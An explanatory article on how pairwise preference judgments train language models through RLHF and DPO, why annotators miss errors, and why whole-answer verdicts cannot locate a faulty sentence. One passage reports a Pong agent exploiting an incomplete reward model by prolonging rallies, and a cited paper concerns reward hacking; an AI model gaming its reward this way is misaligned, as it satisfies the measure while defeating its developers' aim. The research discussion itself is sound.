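# Learning from pairwise comparisons, and why a whole-answer judgment does not show which part is wrong

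## How comparisons between answers become a training signal

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers of language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these judgments and train their models on them. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The judge usually gives one verdict on two complete answers, without indicating which sentence, step or word decided it.

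### Tokens, policy and reward model

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a fragment of a word, at a time. The model that Ziegler and colleagues started from had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each step, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

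Models first acquire these probabilities by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This makes them fluent, but predicting text is a different task from answering well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out that the prediction objective does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong word from a set of synonyms.

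Reinforcement learning offers a different objective. A program takes actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. A language model's actions are the tokens it produces, so the model itself is the policy. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write down a formula that scores how helpful an explanation is. RLHF instead gets the reward from a second neural network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers train it so that its numbers predict human judgments.

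The procedure has three stages: collect comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy to score well on the reward model. It usually starts from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on sample answers written by people.

### Collecting the comparisons

For each prompt, the developer has the model write several answers and asks a judge which is best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so a judge can supply many labels after reading the prompt once.

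Developers have since begun collecting comparisons in more varied ways. Some companies ask users to choose between two answers during ordinary conversations, and many teams use another language model as the judge because human data are expensive. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. Some interfaces also let the judge rate the strength of the preference on a five- or eight-step scale, but developers have often discarded these ratings and trained the reward model only on which answer won.

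People have trouble giving consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that their judges could give consistent comparisons much more easily. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with scoring text, and their tests on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores.

Human inconsistency only partly explains why comparisons can work better than scores. Christiano and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward and so made no mistakes. On the simulated robots, learning from this program's comparisons still worked much better than learning from its scores, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had in effect reduced each reward to its sign, neither kind of label was consistently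 better. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on the task. For open-ended text, where no true score exists, it depends mainly on which kind of judgment people can make reliably.

For example, a user asks why January is cold in Europe. Answer A has five well-written sentences, but the third wrongly puts the Earth at its farthest from the Sun in January, when it is near its closest. Answer B is correct but dull. The judge picks A, perhaps because of the prose or because the judge missed the mistake. The dataset gains one entry, which consists of the prompt, the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B. Such an entry is normal. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer in such data is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense.

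### From verdicts to scores

To turn verdicts into scores, RLHF normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and the higher-scoring answer's chance rises towards 100% as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' points estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

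The reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that puts out one number in place of the token probabilities, so it starts out with a good deal of knowledge about language. Training adjusts it to make the judges' actual verdicts as probable as possible. For one comparison, the quantity to be reduced is the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

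where the logarithm is the natural one. The full loss is the average over all comparisons.

Suppose that partway through training the reward model outputs 1.2 for answer A and 0.4 for answer B. The difference of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of winning. The judge picked A, so the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37. If the judge had picked B, the loss would have been $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17. Training now raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, here 0.31, so a pair that the model already predicts correctly with high confidence hardly changes it.

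Only the difference between scores is meaningful. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would produce the same 69% and the same loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by convention, and they shifted the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. A score of 1.2 thus does not measure how true or how good answer A is.

The entry contains only two texts and a verdict, and the loss depends only on the scores of the two answers, so neither identifies the third sentence as false. In other comparisons, raters may have rejected answers with false statements, and the reward model may learn from these to score such statements low. But training on this comparison raises the score of answer A, even though it contains the false sentence.

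The method was finer-grained in the 2017 experiments, where people compared video clips of one to two seconds. The reward model assigned a value to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these values predicted people's judgments. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They chose the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was going on. In the later work on language, people judged complete answers, and the reward model produced one number for each answer.

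### Training the policy

No judge takes part in the third stage. The policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's token probabilities to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. Their algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which uses another network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward for an unfinished answer.

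The policy does not simply maximise the score. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the current policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ is a number that sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. An answer that has become much more probable than it was under the starting model needs a correspondingly higher score to offset the penalty.

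Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The scores can be badly wrong on text that is very different. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a policy rewarded only for positive sentiment, with no penalty, would write incoherently. Christiano and colleagues saw a related failure in Pong when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model had captured only part of the aim, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. One remedy is to repeat the cycle with new comparisons between answers from the latest policy.

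The policy chooses one token at a time, but Stiennon and colleagues state in a footnote that the reward model gives rewards only for entire summaries. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution. The algorithm adds the reward model's score to the reward for the last token, a marker that ends the answer. Every earlier token gets only the drift penalty.

The penalty can be split into one term per token because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 where the starting model gave 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the token's penalty is $0.05 \times \log 1.5$, or about 0.02. These penalties depend on how far the policy has moved from the starting model, not on whether the answer is true.

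If the policy writes answer A during this stage and the reward model scores it at 1.2, the rewards look like this:

| Part of answer A | Reward from the score | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 and 2, true | 0 | on each token |
| Sentence 3, false | 0 | on each token |
| Sentences 4 and 5, true | 0 | on each token |
| End marker | 1.2 | on this token |

The algorithm then has to work out how much each earlier token contributed to the 1.2, a problem known as credit assignment.

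### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the second and third stages can be merged. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the policy with the highest penalised reward has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Read backwards, this gives the score of an answer as $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference, and the loss for the example becomes

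$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without having it write new answers during training, and the starting model's probabilities provide the limit on drift. When training starts, the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of A winning is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training reduces the loss by making A more probable relative to B. The label still applies to whole answers, and $\pi(A \mid x)$ is the probability of all five sentences together. However, later work has derived scores for single tokens from the same formula.

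### Improving a policy and finding its errors

Training on human comparisons can improve a policy, and for language models the evidence goes back at least to 2019. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human judgments, each picking the best of four continuations of a passage, to train a model to write more descriptively. People preferred its continuations to those of the untuned model 86% of the time. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time, but those of a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries 43% of the time. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of the improvement, but most of it remained after a correction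 for length. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time.

On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3, in 21% of cases compared with 41%. Some of this improvement may be due to the sample answers on which InstructGPT was first trained. It seems likely that the comparisons also helped, even though nobody had marked the made-up passages. If answers containing such passages lose often enough, training on many comparisons makes the model less likely to produce them.

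Comparisons can improve a model without showing what was wrong with a given answer. Stiennon and colleagues could not determine from the comparisons how their summaries had improved, so they asked people to rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality separately, and found the largest gain in coverage. Ziegler and colleagues could only conjecture about why judges liked the output of their summarising models, which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying may have won because it is an easy way to be accurate, or because some judges used it as a quick check for accuracy, and the verdicts are compatible with both. Ouyang and colleagues did have their contractors record whether each answer contained made-up information. A "yes" beside answer A would have added useful information, but someone would still have had to check five sentences to find what was made up.

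## What a judge's single verdict records and what it misses

To compare two answers, a judge has to find the faults in each, weigh them against its merits, and choose one answer, but the dataset records only the choice. If a judge prefers answer A, which contains a false sentence about the Earth and the Sun, the dataset does not show whether the judge missed the error or noticed it and chose A anyway.

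### Noticing errors

To measure how often people overlook mistakes, researchers need pairs whose right verdict they already know. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, made such pairs by planting errors. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write two answers to each of 100 prompts that call for factual answers, asking for five sentences on 80 prompts and eight on the other 20. They then changed one to three facts in one answer, such as a name, a number or a date, while trying to leave the style alone, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In one pair, one answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys and the other gives it nine. A reader who does not know that it has eight cannot tell from the prose which is right.

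Three non-expert annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the pairs ties. When they chose an answer, they chose the more accurate one 76.83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average annotator therefore preferred the more accurate answer in 63 of every 100 pairs and the less accurate one in 19.

Some of the 63 right choices were probably lucky guesses. Suppose that an annotator who spots a planted error always prefers the other answer, and that one who doesn't either calls a tie or picks at random. Random picks would be right about as often as wrong, so the 19 wrong choices imply about 19 lucky right ones. That leaves 44 pairs in which the annotator spotted the error. The estimate is crude, because the two answers also differed in wording, and an annotator may have spotted an error and preferred that answer anyway. But it suggests that annotators missed the planted errors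 in about half of the pairs.

Findeis and colleagues gave the same pairs to AI judges. GPT-4o, asked only to pick the better text, agreed with the known truth 63% of the time. Adding a fact-checking tool, which splits an answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each, raised agreement to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which among other things had the model write its own answer before judging, agreement was 78% without the tool and 80% with it. The prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement. The best tool-assisted judges did better than the human annotators, who agreed with the known truth 77% of the time with ties left out, or about 72% with each tie counted as half right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are probably better judges.

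Comparing two answers may make errors harder to find, at least for a model. *ReFACT* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was worse at detecting false scientific content when it compared two answers than when it judged each separately. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, fell from 0.67 to 0.53.

People also miss errors when finding them is their only task. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a re-check of DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had explained the factual inconsistencies in summaries. A language model proposed further errors, and expert annotators accepted or rejected each one, which raised the count from 1,627 errors to 2,131. Of 500 summaries that the original annotators had marked as consistent, 128 contained an inconsistency. The original annotators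 had the source text for every summary, so they did not need outside knowledge to find these errors.

### Weighing faults against merits

A judge who notices an error still has to decide how much it matters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, estimated how much different errors count. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the ratings from the error marks. Each error's weight in the regression is how many points the expected rating falls when that error is present.

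Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error affected the scores crowdworkers gave to texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, by at least 0.95 points. A factual error lowered it by only 0.35 points, and an inconsistency, meaning that the text misrepresented something in the prompt, lowered it by 0.21. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no weight, but they were so rare in these texts that the regression had little data on them. The crowdworkers saw the texts two at a time but scored them instead of picking winners. If people apply similar weights when they choose between answers, an answer with a false statement can win by being slightly better in other ways.

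The low weight for factual errors could mean that the raters did not much mind the errors or that they missed them. A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that missed errors explain at least part of the low weight. They instructed language models to write in different styles, including a cautious, uncertain one and an authoritative, persuasive one. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers also carefully checked 300 texts to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

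| Style | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Even in texts written with no instruction about style, the crowdworkers reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each of five styles, so the differences in their rates between styles may owe much to chance, but the gap between their rates and the crowdworkers' is too large for that explanation. Unlike an assertive tone, complicated language hardly changed the crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors.

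These missed errors affect the weight of 0.35 in two ways. Raters who do not notice a false statement have no reason to lower the score for it. If the other group also fails to mark the statement, the regression counts the text as free of factual errors, which makes the measured difference smaller. The 0.35 therefore shows how little the factual errors that crowdworkers report affect an ordinary rating, not how much people mind a falsehood they know about.

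The overall impression can also influence which errors people report. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made these answers irrelevant but no less true, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer, which then affects how they judge its details.

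How serious a judge considers an error can also depend on what the judge can see. In the 2025 study *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, people's quality scores for texts varied with the kind of error, and they treated a wrong colour as more serious when they had visual context.

In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues (2025) used some of the 2023 experiment's error types for a dataset of 1,003 prompts in Russian. Three annotators decided which of two answers was better on each of ten error types and which was better overall. These data would allow a new regression on actual comparisons, but the team used them mainly to rank models and test AI judges.

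*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a regression on people's choices between answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, one answer drew on stored information about the participant. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the largest weights, ahead of the relevance of the personal information. Features people can see at a glance still seem to count for a lot. But the regression used 291 comparisons about personalisation, so it does not show how much a false statement counts against an answer.

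### Reducing the result to one choice

Suppose one judge finds a false sentence in answer A but still decides that A is slightly better than B. Another judge misses the sentence and thinks A is far better. Both record a preference for A. A rating scale would show that the second judge preferred A more strongly, but not why.

Ties are also hard to use. The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for them, and a tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the judge cannot tell. Pugachev and colleagues let their annotators choose between "both are good" and "both are bad", but most datasets have at most one label for a tie. In the planted-error experiment, one answer was very probably more accurate than the other in every tied pair.

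A developer who keeps only the clearest verdicts loses a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on only 291 of 821 usable judgments, those in which the participant had called one answer "much better". The 530 it set aside, about two thirds of the total, included 148 ties.

Tool-assisted judges lose information at the same point. The fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues used looks up each claim separately, so the system has a list of claims with the evidence for or against each. A model then reads this list and decides which answer is better. If a developer stores only that decision, as the standard format for comparisons requires, the list of claims and evidence is lost.

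### Differences of taste and missed errors

Two judges who disagree about answers A and B may have different tastes. One may like lively prose and the other short, plain answers, and no fact about the Earth's orbit would resolve that disagreement. They may also disagree because one of them missed the false sentence, and only in that case has a judge failed to detect an error.

A developer could tell these cases apart by showing the judge evidence that the sentence is false. If the judge switches to B, the original verdict was due to a missed error. If the judge still prefers A, the verdict reflects what that person values in an answer.

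*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI judges between judgment errors, which come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability, and judgment biases, which are systematic preferences for irrelevant features such as tone or length. In people the two can be hard to separate. In the 2023 experiment, an assertive tone made crowdworkers less likely to notice that a statement was false, even though tone has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

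When developers combine several verdicts, it matters whether judges disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them missed an error. If tastes differ, a majority vote is a reasonable way to find out what most judges like. But if one judge in three has found a false sentence, the two who missed it outvote the one who was right. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. In the Russian dataset, at least two of the three annotators agreed on which answer was more truthful in 89.3% of cases, and on which was better overall in 89.0%. But they had four options, and even three people choosing at random would produce at least two matching answers 62.5% of the time.

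People also sometimes change their own verdicts. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their earlier pairs again without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the pairs (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called that answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

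A person who has a usual favourite in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time would choose the same answer on two separate occasions with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. On this simple model, the observed 68% means that about one verdict in five goes against the judge's own usual preference. The figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points either way, and all the data come from ten people. The answers concerned the participants' own queries and lives, so the result mostly measures how stable personal taste is, rather than how reliably people find factual errors.

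Some judges may have no settled preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues cite decades of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding a real opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. They argue that this is common for judgments about values. Such a verdict can change after three days even if the judge missed no error and their tastes stayed the same.

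Evidence about detection comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which gave the same annotators better means of checking some pairs than others. They labeled three similar sets of pairs. For one set, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw a language model's notes on the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and how to judge that particular pair. For the third, they followed a full protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.

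The team then measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model's average score on a group of benchmarks. The starting score was 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes from a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before this test, Liu and colleagues had checked that the three sets of pairs gave similar results, and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be. Access to a search engine is unlikely to change anyone's taste in prose, so much of the improvement probably came from annotators catching errors they would otherwise have missed. The protocol's written guidelines may also have brought the annotators' standards closer to those of the benchmarks.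 The scores measure the reward model, not the labels, so they do not show how many verdicts changed. In a related test, language models filtered the data without human help, and the score rose by only 0.1.

### The case for comparisons

Despite these losses, one good reason to ask for a single verdict is speed. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall ratings of a pair of texts and £0.60 for marking the types of error in a pair. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker needed less than about 85 seconds to rate a pair, and might need twice as long to mark its errors. At these rates, a developer can collect twice as many verdicts for the same money. But 85 seconds is very little time to read two long answers and look anything up.

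Comparisons also need no list of possible errors. To collect error marks, researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of error matter and define each one clearly enough for other people to apply. An overall choice can reflect faults that nobody thought to list. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose which answer they would rather receive, without being told whether personalisation was good or bad. When a model was instructed to use personal information wherever it could, participants preferred the answer without it in 49.3% of cases and the personalised one in 34.6%. Such an answer can be intrusive or distracting as a whole even if every personal detail in it is accurate.

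Many qualities of an answer do not belong to a particular passage. An answer can be condescending overall even if no single sentence is, and a missing warning does not appear in the text. A judge can take such things into account when comparing answers but cannot point to a passage that contains them. Even when an error is in a specific passage, people may disagree about which passage it is. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), the passages that two groups of people marked as wrong overlapped with an F1 score of only about 0.20.

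A large number of unreliable verdicts can still favor the more accurate answer on average. In the planted-error experiment, the more accurate answer won 76.83% of the pairs in which an annotator made a choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score 1.2 points higher, so training on such verdicts would still reward accuracy on average, even though annotators probably missed many of the errors. However, collecting more verdicts from similar judges does not correct for errors that almost all of them miss, as can happen with false statements in assertive answers.

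## Why whole-answer comparisons do not determine which part is at fault

Part of the problem would remain even if judges noticed every error and developers could collect unlimited comparisons. The developers could then work out the score of every answer, but they still would not know how much each sentence contributed to it. Comparisons depend only on total scores, and many different sets of sentence values add up to the same total.

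Answer A, on why January is cold in Europe, has a score of 1.2, and its third sentence is false. The table shows three ways of dividing the score.

| Sentence of answer A | Blame on sentence 3 | Even | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2, true | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3, false | −1.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 4, true | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 5, true | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

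Answer B's score is 0.4, so A has a 69% chance of beating B under all three splits. The splits also give the same prediction for A against any other answer. Only one split identifies the false sentence, but no comparison involving A can provide evidence for that split over the other two.

The value of a sentence usually depends on what comes before it. A true sentence, for example, adds little if the answer has already made the same point. If the false sentence had the same value in every answer, a developer could compare answers with and without it and solve for that value, much as Hosking and colleagues solved for the weight of each kind of error. But once values can depend on context, there are many ways to divide the scores of all answers among their sentences without changing the prediction for any comparison.

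### Moving reward between the steps of an answer

To prove this, let the state $s$ be the prompt together with everything written so far. Adding a token gives a new state $s'$. Only one path leads to each state, because the state contains the whole path.

Now let $r$ and $r'$ be two ways of giving a reward to each token, and suppose that they give every complete answer the same total. Define $\Phi(s)$ as the amount by which the rewards under $r'$ have exceeded those under $r$ by the time the answer reaches $s$:

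$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{\text{tokens up to } s} (r' - r)$$

Since only one path leads to $s$, this sum has a single value. The next token changes it by the difference between the two rewards for that token, so

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

$\Phi$ is zero at the prompt because there are no tokens to add up, and it is zero again at the end of every complete answer because the totals are equal.

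Conversely, we can start with any token reward $r$, choose any value of $\Phi$ for each unfinished answer, set $\Phi$ to zero at the prompt and at the end, and calculate $r'$ from the formula. The total over a complete answer stays the same because each intermediate value of $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once. Two token rewards therefore have equal totals exactly when they differ in this way.

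Researchers call this change potential shaping, and $\Phi$ the potential. Turning the split that blames sentence 3 into the even split requires a potential of −0.36, −0.72, 0.72 and 0.36 after the first four sentences and zero at the end. The potential rises by 1.44 over the third sentence, which raises that sentence's value from −1.2 to 0.24. Other answers with the same opening sentences get the same changed values there, and changes to their later sentences offset these, so each answer's total stays the same.

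A 200-token answer passes through 199 unfinished states, and the potential can take any value at each one. Any list of 200 numbers that adds up to the answer's score is therefore a possible division of that score among the tokens. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the scores of all answers to one prompt could also shift by the same amount, which corresponds to a nonzero potential at the prompt.

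In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for decision problems in general, where several paths can lead to the same state and chance can affect what happens next. Comparisons between complete trajectories (sequences of states and actions) determine the reward only up to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. They also do not determine the rewards for steps that can never occur. The paper's shaping formula multiplies $\Phi(s')$ by a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

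A companion theorem covers comparisons between fragments, which can start anywhere and have any length. These comparisons remove the freedom to shape the reward and leave only the rewards for impossible steps undetermined. A fragment can be a single step, so comparing it with an empty fragment reveals the reward for that step alone.

Both theorems assume unlimited data and judges whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this formula, how often judges make mistakes shows how far apart two scores are. If A beats B 69% of the time, the gap between their scores must be 0.8. A judge who always picked the higher-scoring answer would reveal only which score was higher. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons without noise therefore contain less information about the reward.

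### How people judge fragments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of one to two seconds. Comparing clips could determine the reward for each moment more precisely than comparing whole games. But if two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every moment raises both clips' total rewards equally, so comparing them cannot determine the constant.

The constant can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. If the learned reward is two points too high at every step, the agent gains a point per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal. For a language model, a similar error in the reward for each token would favour longer answers.

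Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but most people would presumably prefer the second. People may instead judge by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available ones.

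To compare the two models, the researchers taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid in which coins, roadblocks and road surfaces had known dollar values. They collected 1,812 preferences between short clips from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Both models are far from perfect, and participants would have struggled to work out the best route in some clips.

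If people judge by regret, comparing fragments will not identify the reward for each step. Regret adds up how much worse each action was than the best one, and potential shaping changes the rewards without changing those differences. Those differences are more useful than the rewards for finding a mistake, however. For complete answers to the same prompt, summed reward and regret predict the same preferences, so switching from one model to the other does not resolve the ambiguity about which part is at fault.

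Researchers sometimes settle such ambiguities by assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons to correct a reward written by hand. When a comparison contradicts this reward, the program could raise the reward for the winner or lower the reward for the loser. The comparison does not determine which, so the researchers favour lowering the loser's, reasoning that handwritten rewards are often too generous. This worked well on their benchmarks. They compare whole trajectories partly to avoid relying on a model of how people judge fragments, and so give up the extra information that fragments can provide.

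### Harmless for training but not for diagnosis

Potential shaping does not change which policy is best. It shifts the total for every answer to a prompt by the same amount, which may be zero, so the expected totals of all policies also shift equally and their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in general. The drift penalty in RLHF does not change this conclusion, because it depends only on the policy's probabilities. A developer who wants only the best policy could use any of the three splits of answer A, although a training algorithm may find that policy faster with some splits than with others.

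A developer looking for the false sentence would reach a different conclusion from each split. The even split gives sentence 3 the same credit as the others, and the split with everything at the end gives sentence 5 all the credit. The running total for an unfinished answer also depends on the split. After three sentences, A's total is 0.72 under the even split and zero under the other two. The comparisons do not determine these totals, so a developer could not rely on them to abandon poor answers early.

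Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar distinction for programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour. An inaccurate account of someone's goals may be good enough for imitating them, but understanding what they want requires an accurate one.

Whole-answer comparisons contain some information about single sentences. With enough comparisons, a developer would know the total score of every possible answer and could calculate how much the expected total rises or falls when the policy writes a particular sentence. This change is the sentence's advantage, and shaping does not affect it.

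But the advantage depends on what the policy usually writes next. Suppose the second sentence of A correctly says that the Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. If the policy nearly always follows this with the false claim about January, the expected total falls as soon as the true sentence appears, and the false sentence causes little further change. If the policy usually continues correctly, nearly all of the fall comes at the false sentence. The advantage therefore shows where the expected total changed, which may be before the error.

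### How many comparisons it takes to find one error

Developers cannot compare every possible answer, but they may need only a few comparisons to find an error if they choose the answers carefully. Suppose that exactly one of an answer's 20 sentences is false. A comparison with two possible outcomes provides at most one bit of information, so four comparisons can distinguish at most $2^4 = 16$ possibilities. To be sure of finding the false sentence, a developer therefore needs at least five comparisons.

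Five comparisons are enough to find one false sentence in a 20-sentence answer if someone can supply a correct replacement for every sentence and the judge never makes a mistake. Replacements for true sentences must also make the same point equally well. The developer makes two copies of the answer, replacing sentences 1 to 10 in one and sentences 11 to 20 in the other. Only one copy still contains the error, so the judge prefers the other copy, and the error was in the half replaced in that copy. The developer then splits that half in the same way until one sentence remains.

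The developer then repeats the procedure on the sentences that could still contain the error. If the error was in the first ten sentences, the developer replaces sentences 1 to 5 in one new copy and sentences 6 to 10 in the other. The number of possible sentences falls from 20 to 10, then to 5, to at most 3, to at most 2, and finally to 1.

In practice, someone with a correct replacement for every sentence could usually find the error without this procedure, by checking where a replacement contradicts the original. The procedure mainly shows that the minimum of five is achievable.

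If the judge's verdict is wrong at random 10% of the time, each comparison provides at most 0.53 bits:

$$1 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53$$

The minimum then rises to about eight comparisons, since $4.3 / 0.53 \approx 8.1$. A simple search needs more than that to be reliable. In a five-step search, all five verdicts are right only 59% of the time. Asking for three verdicts at each step and following the majority raises this to 87%, but requires 15 comparisons.

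Human judges may do much worse. In Findeis and colleagues' planted-error experiment, annotators who chose an answer picked the less accurate one 23% of the time. At that error rate, the minimum would be about 20 comparisons. All these figures assume that judges err independently of one another.

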